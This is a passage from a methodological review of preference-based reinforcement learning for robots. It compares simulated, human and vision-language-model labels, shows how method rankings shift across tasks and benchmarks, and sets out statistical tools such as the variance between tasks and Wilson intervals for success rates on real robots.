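Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested such rivals in *RIME*. RIME adds a filter to PEBBLE that drops labels far from the reward model's prediction and flips those furthest from it. They compared it with methods including MRN, SURF and RUNE, which are designed to learn from fewer labels. The table shows average returns on two tasks. The Mistake rows are averaged over five error rates from 10 to 30%, with ten runs at each rate. The other rows are averaged over five runs.

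| Task | Teacher | PEBBLE | MRN | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | Oracle | 877 | 914 | 959 |
| Walker-walk | Equal | 931 | 943 | 955 |
| Walker-walk | Skip | 904 | 920 | 951 |
| Walker-walk | Myopic | 763 | 882 | 952 |
| Walker-walk | Mistake | 692 | 537 | 838 |
| Quadruped-walk | Oracle | 620 | 683 | 678 |
| Quadruped-walk | Equal | 743 | 667 | 784 |
| Quadruped-walk | Skip | 776 | 653 | 756 |
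| Quadruped-walk | Myopic | 623 | 526 | 688 |
| Quadruped-walk | Mistake | 209 | 140 | 416 |

On Walker-walk, MRN beats PEBBLE with each of the first four teachers, by 46 points on average, but trails it by 155 points with the Mistake teacher. That deficit is about three standard errors if the published spread covers all 50 runs of each method. A paper that tested only with Oracle would have ranked MRN above PEBBLE, even though PEBBLE would have been better for a user whose labels contained random errors. Cheng and colleagues also found that some methods that matched or beat PEBBLE at low error rates became ineffective as the rate rose.

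On Quadruped-walk, MRN comes first with Oracle and last with every other teacher. With five runs, none of the gaps under the first four teachers is significant. But under each of those four teachers, the three methods finish in the same order on Hammer, an arm task, as on Quadruped-walk. If all orders were equally likely, four such matches would occur by chance about once in 1,300 tries. The pattern was found by looking back over the results, so new runs are needed to confirm it.

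### Errors that depend on what the clips show

Unlike Mistake, which errs at random, people probably err by confusing clips that look alike or by missing a small detail that decides which clip is better. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), a different group from those behind RLDiscover and the survival-instinct study, built simulated teachers whose errors concentrate on certain kinds of pair. One mislabels pairs of clips with similar states and actions, and another mislabels pairs that a neural network encodes similarly. A third errs when the robot uses much larger torques in one clip than in the other. A fourth flips the labels of pairs whose clips get the closest scores from the current reward model, and three more combine that rule with one of the others.

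These errors often lowered RIME's scores more than random errors did, but not consistently. With 10% of labels wrong, RIME scored lower with these errors than with random ones in 20 of 24 comparisons on three locomotion tasks. With 20% wrong, it did so in 11 of 24.

The paper also gives results for PEBBLE, so readers can check whether the ranking of the two methods changes. The table shows RIME's lead over PEBBLE in points of return, with five runs per method. Negative numbers mean PEBBLE was ahead.

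| Where the errors fall | Walker, 20% wrong | Walker, 30% | Cheetah, 20% | Cheetah, 30% | Quadruped, 20% | Quadruped, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 70 | −172 | −28 | 8 | 152 | 183 |
| Similar segments | 64 | 156 | 29 | −19 | 118 | 79 |
| Similarly encoded segments | 248 | 467 | −54 | −121 | 141 | 45 |
| Unequal torques | 42 | 416 | 60 | 134 | 218 | 90 |
| Close for the reward model | 46 | 218 | −33 | −140 | 135 | 49 |
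| Close and similar | 195 | −22 | −126 | −219 | 4 | 2 |
| Close and similarly encoded | 27 | −161 | −252 | −7 | 180 | 48 |
| Close and unequal torques | 52 | 121 | −32 | 46 | 138 | −19 |

With 20% of labels wrong, the better method depends much more on the task than on the kind of error. RIME leads in every row on Walker and Quadruped, and PEBBLE leads in six of eight rows on Cheetah. Within each of these columns, the leads vary about as much as chance would produce with five runs.

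On Walker with 30% of labels wrong, PEBBLE leads by 172 points when the errors are random, but RIME leads by 416 when they fall on pairs with unequal torques. This swing of 588 points is about 3.5 standard errors, the clearest sign in these results that the kind of error can determine which method scores higher.

But RIME's score in the random-error row is doubtful. It averaged 363, whereas Cheng and colleagues originally reported 741 for the same task, error rate and number of labels. With that score, RIME would have led with random errors too. Having another group run the method changed its score by 378 points, more than most changes of teacher did.

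Li and colleagues conclude that methods without a filter can outperform RIME in most settings. They report that RIME was not the best of four methods in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. But if all four were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time, so RIME came first less often than its average rival on Cheetah and more often on Walker and Quadruped.

### Fifty people per pair

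The largest comparison with human judges is *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024). It used one two-legged robot and three tasks: standing, walking and running. In each of ten feedback rounds, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips. They could prefer either clip, call a tie or say they couldn't tell, and the majority answer became the label. Overall, 2,033 people gave about 280,000 judgements. The learning method was PEBBLE with an extra step that teaches the reward model how the robot moves.

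Each reward model learned from 100 pairs per round, 1,000 in total. The last round came at step 190,000, and the policies then continued training until step 500,000 without new labels. For comparison, the researchers trained the same method on labels from an Oracle teacher. The table gives returns as a share of those achieved by an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over ten seeds.

| Stage | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
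|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round | Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| After the first round | Simulated | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Up to the last round | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to the last round | Simulated | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round | Simulated | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The first round gives the cleanest comparison because both kinds of teacher judged the same pairs. Human labels led to better performance on all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that ties explain this, since the crowd often judged pairs to be tied and the simulated teacher never did. That fits B-Pref's finding that the Equal teacher beat Oracle on Quadruped-walk. Human and simulated labels matched on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and only 58% for running. Running still had the smallest gap in performance, so two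 teachers can disagree on many pairs and train similar policies.

After the last round, the policies trained on simulated labels pulled ahead of those trained on human labels. Metcalf and colleagues argue that people can no longer guide a policy well once its behaviour is close to the target. But the judges agreed with each other more as training went on, with Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) rising from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. They may have been agreeing on something that the reward formula doesn't measure. The same formula produced the simulated labels and the scores, so any such difference in taste counts against the human labels. The data cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

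Agreement was also a poor guide to which labels to keep. After the first round, training on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement gave 0.56 on walking and 0.55 on standing, compared with 0.87 and 0.66 for 100 random pairs.

For each of the ten seeds, the researchers drew a different random 100 of the labelled pairs, but all the labels came from one crowd, so the results don't show how much a second crowd would have changed them. In the human test of PAWS, by contrast, each run used a different person's labels. The majority vote of 50 people is also much more consistent than the single person who labels each pair in most applications.

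The published spreads can't be used for a t-test either, because the spread for a whole run equals the pooled spread of its two stages and so includes the rise in performance during training. The gap of 0.35 on standing is large enough to be convincing anyway, but the gap of 0.07 on running may not be.

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that simulated labels are a reasonable substitute for human labels when developing methods and testing their components. They also warn that conclusions about final performance may not carry over to people. Since they trained only one learning method, their results can't show whether human labels would change how several methods rank.

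### A drone pilot's reward against the designer's own eye

Merk and colleagues studied a task for which a formula is harder to write, making a small drone fly continuous vertical loops. Their hand-written reward favours speed along a circle and penalises leaving its plane and jerky commands. Their method, REC, trains five reward models and treats their average and their spread at each step as a bell curve. The predicted preference is then

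P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (mean total of A − mean total of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the models disagree strongly about a pair, the prediction moves towards 50%. REC also gives the policy a bonus for visiting states on which the models disagree, and restarts the worst of the five before each update.

With 1,000 simulated labels and three seeds, REC scored 382 ± 81 (standard deviation), the standard Preference PPO 239 ± 158, and an agent trained on the hand-written reward 432 ± 191. Merk and colleagues report that REC reached 88.4% of the reward-trained agent's score and Preference PPO 55.2%. Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.26 for the difference between REC and Preference PPO, with a 95% interval from roughly −180 to 470 points. On Walker-walk, REC scored 815 and Preference PPO 719, with a p-value just above 0.05. All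 these scores come from the best checkpoint, which the researchers chose using the hand-written reward.

They then trained REC on 1,000 labels from one person, who had also designed the reward. Excluding ties, the person's labels matched the formula's on 561 of 924 pairs (60.7%), compared with 50% expected by chance. Merk and colleagues take this as evidence that the formula misses qualities such as smoothness and timing. That is plausible, but the person never judged the same pair twice, so their consistency is unknown. The program also picked many of the pairs because its reward models made conflicting predictions about them, which probably made those pairs harder than average.

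All four policies flew the loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training: one trained on the reward, one trained with Preference PPO on simulated labels, and two trained with REC, on simulated and human labels respectively. This is good evidence that preference-trained policies can work outside the simulator, but it doesn't show which method is better, because the policy that did worst in simulation also flew the loops. REC also learned a vertical figure-eight, for which nobody had written a reward, from human labels alone. Merk and colleagues did not train Preference PPO on human labels, so REC's lead over it is untested with those labels.

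### Human labels and the order of methods

Cheng and colleagues compared RIME and PEBBLE on human labels. Five students with no background in robotics judged clips of Hopper, knowing only that it should do backflips. Their answers differed from an expert's hand-written backflip reward nearly 40% of the time. With 100 of these labels, RIME learned consecutive backflips and clearly beat PEBBLE. RIME also beat PEBBLE in most of the tests with random mistakes. The human-label result is encouraging for RIME, but it comes from one task and one small group of judges, and the score again came from the hand-written reward, which the judges often disagreed with.

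Metcalf and colleagues noted in 2024 that earlier studies with human labels had not compared algorithms under both human and simulated teachers. Nobody appears to have since compared a full set of rival methods this way on several tasks, with enough runs to tell whether the methods rank differently under the two kinds of teacher.

### Labels from vision-language models

A vision-language model can label thousands of pairs, but its errors aren't random either. Li and colleagues had three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, compare pictures from CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. The smallest model mislabelled 46% of pairs, close to guessing, yet the agent trained on its labels reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was random. Most of the model's errors fell on nearly identical pictures, where a wrong label does little harm. The share of wrong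 labels therefore isn't enough to predict how well an agent will learn.

With the two larger models, which made far fewer errors, random errors gave the better returns (−22 against −158, and −23 against −46). Li and colleagues ran these models with only one seed, so the reversal could be due to chance. On Meta-World's Soccer task, the three models mislabelled 30% to 46% of pairs, and no policy solved the task. These tests compare sources of labels rather than learning methods.

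*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* does compare methods on such labels. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, either picked the better of two pictures or ranked three to five at once. The order of the eight configurations changed from task to task. RL-VLM-F, an older method that has the model describe both pictures before it chooses, came first on Drawer Open with 92% success but tied for last on Door Close with 39%. With five seeds and standard errors of up to 22 points, much of this variation could be chance. The paper tested nine matched pairs of configurations that used the same rankings in different ways. The smallest p-value was 0.045, which rose to 0.405 after a Holm correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni's. The study did not train the same configurations on labels from the ground-truth reward, so it can't show whether the model's labels changed the configurations' order.

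The researchers also had to search for tasks that the model could judge. They tried several camera positions, made the robot transparent so it would not hide the object, and found that the models they tested struggled with grasping. A smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful policy on Meta-World's Reach task. The published success rates therefore come from tasks where the labels were already good enough to learn from.

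## From a few simulated tasks to other tasks and robots

Suppose a new method beats an older one on four simulated tasks, and the result has passed every check so far. The researchers tuned both methods equally, the tasks depend on the preferences, and human labels rank the methods in the same order as simulated labels. Someone with a fifth task still can't tell whether the gain will carry over, because that also depends on how much the gain varies from task to task. Intervals that treat the four tasks as fixed don't include this variation.

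### Gains that vary between tasks

The *true gain* on a task is the difference between two methods' average scores over unlimited runs. *Method-by-task interaction* is the variation of that gain from one task to another. Let d be the standard deviation of the true gain between tasks, and s the standard deviation of single runs, the same for both methods. If researchers test T tasks with n runs per method on each, their average gain estimates the average true gain over all tasks of that kind, with

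variance = d²/T + 2s²/(nT).

The observed gain on one task differs from the average gain across all tasks for two reasons. The true gain varies between tasks with standard deviation d, which adds d² to the variance of the observed gain. Each method's score also varies between runs with standard deviation s, so each method's mean over n runs adds s²/n. Averaging over T independent tasks divides the total variance by T.

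The table uses d = 10 points and s = 15 points.

| Tasks | Runs per method on each task | Total runs per method | Standard error of the average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 6.0 |
| 4 | unlimited | unlimited | 5.0 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 3.1 |

With four tasks, even unlimited runs only lower the standard error from 6.9 to 5.0, because more runs shrink only the second term. Twenty tasks with five runs each lower it to 3.1. In practice, adding tasks helps even more than this, because researchers have to estimate the spread between tasks from the tasks they tested. With four tasks, there are 3 degrees of freedom, which sets the threshold at 3.18 standard errors, so an average gain typically has to reach about 22 points to be significant. With twenty tasks, about 6.5 points are enough.

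The second term depends only on the total number of runs, so for a fixed budget it is better to spread the runs over more tasks. But one or two runs per task give almost no information about any single task, and every added task needs its own checks and possibly its own tuning.

### Estimating the interaction from a published table

A reader can estimate d from any paper that reports scores for each task. The gain on each task is the difference between the two methods' scores. The variance of these gains includes noise between runs, which equals the average squared standard error of the differences. Subtracting this noise from the variance gives an estimate of d². For the interval, the standard deviation of the gains divided by √T already includes both the noise between runs and the variation between tasks.

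Taranovic and colleagues give enough detail to do this for PAWS on ten Meta-World tasks. The table compares the Transformer version of PAWS with plain imitation at 50 labels. At 500 labels, it compares that version with the strongest older method, Preference Transformer (the reward model used in PT+IQL).

| | 50 labels, against imitation | 500 labels, against Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|
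| Average gain in success rate | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| 95% interval, same ten tasks | 2.5 to 8.3 | 3.5 to 5.9 |
| 95% interval, other tasks of this kind | −3.7 to 14.5 | 1.4 to 8.0 |
| Estimated d | 12 | 4 |

With 50 labels, PAWS's lead over imitation on these ten tasks is very unlikely to be due to chance. But its gains range from −10 to 25 points across the tasks, so the interval for other tasks includes zero. If true gains follow a bell curve with this mean and spread, PAWS would do worse than imitation on about a third of similar tasks. With 500 labels, the lead is slightly smaller but varies much less from task to task, so it supports a broader claim.

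### Benchmark tasks are not a random sample

The formula assumes that researchers draw tasks at random from a population, but the designers of tasks such as Hopper chose bodies that are easy to simulate and goals that are easy to express mathematically. Researchers tend to keep the tasks on which existing algorithms learn something, and they develop new methods on those tasks for years, which probably makes gains there larger than elsewhere. The width of the interval for "other tasks of this kind" is therefore best read as a lower limit on the real uncertainty.

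Similarity between tasks adds to the problem. Ten Meta-World tasks share one arm, one table and one style of reward, so a method that suits one of them will tend to suit the others. If the true gains on any two tasks have a correlation of ρ, the first term of the variance becomes

(d²/T) × [1 + (T − 1)ρ].

With ρ = 0.3, twenty tasks provide as much information about robot tasks in general as three independent ones, and the standard error in the example doubles from 3.1 to 6.2. Adding tasks from the same suite cannot reduce it below 5.5. One task from a different suite can add more information than several from the same suite.

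### Two versions of Hopper

Results can differ even between tasks with the same name. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) tested algorithms for ordinary reinforcement learning on Gym's Hopper and on its counterpart in the DeepMind Control Suite. Both use MuJoCo and have the same goal, but the DeepMind version has an extra body part and joint, gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step, and continues the episode after a fall.

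Three of the algorithms learn from reward. SAC learns only from real experience. MBPO (Model-Based Policy Optimization) and ALM (Aligned Latent Models) are *model-based*: they also learn to predict the results of the robot's actions, and train the policy partly on these predicted steps. Voelcker and colleagues ran each algorithm with 30 seeds. On Gym's Hopper, the two model-based algorithms matched or beat SAC. On the DeepMind version, the model-based algorithms earned no reward, while SAC learned something but struggled.

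Thirty runs, far more than most papers use, make the result on each version more certain. But a researcher who had tested only one version would still have drawn a confident conclusion that does not hold for the other.

Early endings seemed a likely cause of the difference between the two versions of Hopper, so Voelcker and colleagues also ran Gym's version without them. SAC and ALM scored about as well as before, and only MBPO did poorly. On the DeepMind version, moderate tuning didn't fix either model-based algorithm, ALM or MBPO, but a later model-based method, TD-MPC2, performs well there.

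The fourth algorithm, DIAYN, receives no reward and tries to learn skills that are easy to tell apart. In the original results on Gym's Hopper, it learned a variety of dynamic movements. On the DeepMind version, the robot moved into a distinct pose for each skill and stayed there. A fall doesn't end the episode in that version, so lying still in different positions is an easy way to make skills distinguishable. The evidence is only pictures of eight skills from one run, but it suggests that the original result depended on a detail of the task that nobody had counted as part of the method.

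Voelcker and colleagues argue that researchers have never established what these benchmarks represent. Researchers would need to test whether results generalise within a category such as "Hopper" or "legged robot", even though the names suggest they should.

### Winning on Gym and failing on DeepMind Control

In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) found the same pattern on more tasks, again in ordinary reinforcement learning. They compared SAC with MBPO, which adds imagined data to SAC, on six Gym tasks and 15 DeepMind Control tasks, with six seeds per task. Both methods used the same settings, so any difference comes from the imagined data.

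On the Gym tasks, MBPO learned faster than SAC and ended with higher returns. On six of the 15 DeepMind tasks, it never improved on a random policy, while SAC began to learn at once. On the other nine, it learned more slowly than SAC or about as fast. ALM failed on the same six tasks, although it uses a different base algorithm and explores differently.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then tried several fixes. Even with perfect predictions from the simulator in place of the learned ones, MBPO did not consistently beat SAC in four of the six environments they tested. Periodically resetting the networks helped MBPO on some tasks, but it helped SAC more. They concluded at the time that the gap is fundamental.

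MBPO had about 1,000 citations by late 2024, yet only two studies had reported testing it on DeepMind Control. One likely reason is that the original code is slow. It would have taken more than 100 days on a graphics processor to run the comparison on the six failed tasks, while a faster version written by Barkley and Fridovich-Keil took about four days.

### DPPO in 2023 and 2026

Rankings of preference methods can reverse too. IPO, for example, ranked first on Three-legged Ant with noisy labels but second to last on Hopper. DPPO is a more prominent case because the reversal concerns the main claim made for a published method.

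In the 2023 tests by An and colleagues, DPPO beat PT+IQL by 11.1 points on D4RL locomotion. It also led on two datasets in which a robot hand manipulates a pen (75.7 against 48.0 on average) and on two from a simulated kitchen (51.0 against 44.1). On the pen datasets, it also scored higher than IQL trained on the true reward. It beat PT+IQL on eight of the ten datasets overall.

In the PAWS tests, DPPO was the weakest method. Its success rate on the ten Meta-World tasks averaged 13% with 50 labels and 14% with 500, compared with 46% and 57% for imitation. It also did poorly on robots on which it had done well in 2023. With 500 labels, its return on Hopper was 74, compared with 401 for imitation and 552 for Preference Transformer. Its return on HalfCheetah was negative.

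The two tests differed in many ways at once:

| | An and colleagues | Taranovic and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 3 Gym robots, a robot hand, a kitchen arm | 10 Meta-World tasks, 4 Gym robots |
| Labels | 100 to 500 from people | 50 or 500 from an expert policy |
| Unlabelled recordings | large | none |
| Recorded behaviour | D4RL mixtures, some with human demonstrations | equal shares from four stages of one agent's training |
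| Locomotion episodes | up to 1,000 steps, with early endings for Hopper and Walker | always 250 steps |
| Score | normalised return | success rate or return, at the peak of a smoothed curve |
| Runs | 5 | 10 |
| Who ran DPPO | its inventors | a rival group |

The choice of robot can't be the main cause, because DPPO also failed on Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah. The source of the labels probably isn't either, because DPPO kept its lead when An and colleagues repeated their locomotion tests with labels from the true reward.

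The missing unlabelled recordings are the most obvious explanation for DPPO's poor result, but they may not fully explain it. DPPO first trains a network on the labelled pairs to predict preferences, then uses it to label many more pairs from the unlabelled recordings, and trains the policy on those. Without those recordings, the policy sees only the labelled segments. However, imitation had no extra recordings either and did far better. Ten times as many labels barely helped DPPO but raised Preference Transformer from 50% to 74%. DPPO also came last of four preference methods in Choi and colleagues' Meta-World tests, where the labelled pairs were a small part of the recordings.

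Settings are another possible cause, since the PAWS paper's list of baseline settings leaves out DPPO. Running DPPO on the PAWS locomotion tasks with and without a large unlabelled dataset would help considerably to separate these causes. For now, the 2023 result supports a claim about DPPO with plenty of unlabelled data on D4RL, and the 2026 result supports one about DPPO without such data.

### Success rates on real robots

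On a real robot, a person usually has to reset the scene after each attempt, so trials are scarce and scores are mostly counts of successes. The Wilson interval suits such counts. For a success rate p in m trials, with z = 1.96 for 95%, it is

[ p + z²/(2m) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/m + z²/(4m²) ) ] / (1 + z²/m).

The Wilson interval gives sensible results near 0 and 100%, unlike the simpler p ± 2 standard errors. For ten successes in ten trials, it runs from 72% to 100%, while the simpler formula gives an interval of zero width.

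| Trials | 95% interval for an observed success rate of 80% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 300 | 75% to 84% |

Detecting an improvement in success rate from 80% to 90% with 80% power takes about 200 trials per policy, while detecting one from 40% to 78% takes about 22. These estimates assume independent trials and apply to individual trained policies, so they don't account for variation between training runs.

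In *PAVE*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took the rare step of measuring that variation on a real robot. They trained their method and a matched control three times each and tested every policy 100 times on each of two tasks, for a total of 1,200 trials. On an organising task, PAVE succeeded 85.7 ± 3.5% of the time and the control 80.0 ± 1.0%, where ± is the standard deviation between training runs. On pouring, the figures were 92.0 ± 2.0% and 84.7 ± 1.5%. Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.10 for organising, with a confidence interval for the difference of roughly −2 to 14 points, and about 0.01 for pouring, with an interval of 3 to 11 points. With 100 trials per policy on each task, chance in the tests alone would produce standard deviations of about three to four points, so these results show no sign that retraining added much variation.

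In simulation, PAVE led a matched control by 5.0 points on one suite and 4.5 on another, close to the gains on the robot. These results are encouraging, but they aren't quite evidence about preference learning. PAVE uses a program, without human comparisons, to mark recorded actions as better or worse, and the control in the simulated tests used such marks too. PAVE differed from that control by adding a prediction task during training.

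### Preference-tuned policies from simulation to hardware

Several recent studies apply preference learning to pretrained robot policies. Many of these policies are *vision-language-action models*, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements.

Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, tested one preference method on both simulated and real arms. In each round, the robot makes a few dozen attempts and the method selects the preferred ones. Training then fits one branch of the policy to the preferred attempts and another to all successful attempts so far. The robot acts on

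all + 5 × (preferred − all),

where each word stands for that branch's output. The factor of 5 pushes the policy beyond anything it has yet done.

On a real WidowX arm that moves a cube to a plate, three rounds with 150 attempts raised the height of the cube's path from 10.7 to 19.8 cm. In other tests, the arm became 1.83 times as fast and threw the cube about 4.5 times as far. The success rate stayed above 90% in most rounds. With 30 attempts per round, 27 successes would give a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 97%, so the tests could have missed a moderate loss of reliability.

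Rho and colleagues compared PrefPI with four alternatives, including DPO, and the ranking depended on the task. PrefPI came first at making a robot work faster and at changing where it dropped a can. On a task that rewarded a detour, FDPP, which learns a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning, took a larger detour and succeeded more often, while PrefPI's success rate fell to about 30%. When the goal was only a higher success rate, repeatedly imitating successful attempts did slightly better than PrefPI on two of three tasks. These comparisons were all in simulation, so the test on a real arm shows that PrefPI works on hardware but not how it ranks there.

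*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on real hardware. People judged pairs of attempts separately on qualities they named themselves, such as speed or carefulness. Across four tasks on a real Franka arm and two in simulation, learning from these judgments outperformed alternatives based on success labels or a single overall preference by 38 percentage points. A gain that large would be detectable in a modest number of trials. But the real tasks, such as folding shorts and setting a table, differ from the simulated ones, so the comparison can't show whether the ranking of methods in simulation predicts their ranking on real robots.

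DPO needs matched pairs, which a real robot can rarely produce because it can rarely return to the same situation. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoid pairs in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*. In their method, HAPO, a person takes over when the robot gets into trouble. Training treats the ten steps before the takeover as undesirable and the person's corrections as desirable.

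Xia and colleagues used HAPO to fine-tune OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, on four simulated tasks, and also tried it on a real packing task. In simulation, they ran 50 trials per task under three new seeds, which change the test conditions but not the training. Even if that means 150 trials per task, the starting policy's 44% success rate on one task has a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 52%.

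None of these studies runs a full set of rival preference methods on the same tasks both in simulation and on a robot. The drone experiment by Merk and colleagues comes close, but it didn't rank the methods on hardware. Whether simulated rankings hold on real robots remains largely untested.

The size of a gain can also differ between simulation and a real robot. PrefPI shifted behaviour more on the real arm than in simulation, with fewer attempts. Rho and colleagues suspected that a more varied starting policy is easier to steer. To test this in simulation, they trained two policies on demonstrations with the same average height but different ranges, 12.5 to 17.5 cm and 14 to 16 cm. After steering, the policy trained on the wider range reached about 24 cm with over 85% success, and the other reached about 20 cm with roughly 50%. The starting policy on the real arm was also more varied than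 its simulated counterparts, which may explain the larger shift.

### Holding out tasks and varying the physics

A paper can support a broader claim without testing every robot, but the tests it needs depend on whether the claim is about a trained policy or a method. A trained policy generalises if it performs well on a new task without further training. Most preference-learning papers instead imply that their method generalises, meaning that using it to train a new policy on a new task produces good results.

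To evaluate a method on held-out tasks, researchers choose all its settings on one group of tasks, freeze those settings, and report scores on another group. This removes the advantage of tuning to the test tasks, but it doesn't establish how the held-out tasks relate to the reader's own.

*Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux et al., 2026) shows how to define that relation, although its subject is heating and cooling in buildings. It uses a generator that draws each building's size, insulation, windows and climate from stated ranges. The paper generates 1,000 buildings of each of six types and splits the 6,000 into training and test sets. The test buildings are a random sample of the generator's output, so the variance formula applies to them unchanged, with that output as the population. Separate tests change the goal, the building's physics, the available controls or the type of building,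 so a failure points to a particular kind of change.

A similar generator for robots could vary limb lengths, masses, motors and rewards. Taboga and colleagues note that existing robotics benchmarks often vary only a parameter such as friction or the position of a target. These variations are easy to make, and they matter because a real robot's friction never quite matches the simulator's. But gains on twenty Hoppers that differ only in friction are highly correlated, so they support a claim about Hopper under varied friction and add little evidence about arms or four-legged robots.

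### Fixing the tasks in advance

Choosing which tasks to report after seeing the results can produce an apparent average gain even when the true average is zero. In the earlier example, with d = 10, s = 15 and five runs per method, suppose the average true gain over all tasks is zero. If researchers test ten tasks and report the best six, those six will show an average gain of about eight points.

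Retraining on new seeds would only cut the gain to about four points. Those four points are real on the six tasks, because the researchers kept tasks that happen to suit their method, and they disappear only on new tasks. Researchers can prevent this selection by publishing the list of tasks before the experiments or by following a rule such as using every task in a suite.

### Experiments on why a method works

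Explaining a result can extend it further than testing a few more tasks, because readers then know what to check on their own. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil followed their 2024 study with *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), on why MBPO failed. MBPO trains one network to predict both the robot's next state and the reward. On DeepMind's Humanoid-stand task, the two have very different scales, and errors in the reward counted for too little in training. The network predicted rewards near zero, and since most of MBPO's training data comes from the network's predictions, the agent learned to expect almost no reward whatever it did.

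Rescaling each predicted quantity fixed the reward predictions, and the policy began to improve. To match SAC, the network also had to predict the next state directly. It had been predicting the change from one state to the next, which made its predictions very uncertain on this task. With both changes, MBPO beat SAC on five of seven DeepMind tasks where it had previously failed, and it kept its gains on Gym. The two exceptions were Hopper tasks. The same changes fixed two related algorithms that had inherited the problem.

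Two design choices that Gym had never exposed therefore caused most of the gap, which had looked fundamental a year earlier. The result also gives users something to measure on a new task, namely whether the network predicts rewards correctly.

The preference labels in PAWS compare segments of 64 steps, so they constrain the sum of the step scores in a segment but not how that sum is divided among the steps. Most preference-learning methods still train the policy on scores for single steps. Taranovic and colleagues argue that this is a mistake. PAWS instead gives every action in a segment the same weight, based on the segment's total score.

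One experiment tested the argument by keeping the scoring network and changing only the weights. With 500 labels and the simpler of two networks, weighting whole segments gave 78% success on average, compared with 67% for weighting single steps. Whole segments were better on nine of ten tasks. Treating the tasks as a sample, the 95% interval for the gain is about 7 to 17 percentage points. The same calculation for PAWS against imitation with 50 labels gave an interval that included zero, so the evidence here for weighting whole segments is more general than the evidence for PAWS's lead over imitation.

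The explanation also implies that the advantage should disappear when good and bad actions alternate within a segment, because one weight for the whole segment treats them all the same. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to do better on recordings of an expert with random noise added to each action, the kind of data that Hejna and colleagues used, but did not run that comparison. It would be a stronger test of their explanation than adding an eleventh Meta-World task.
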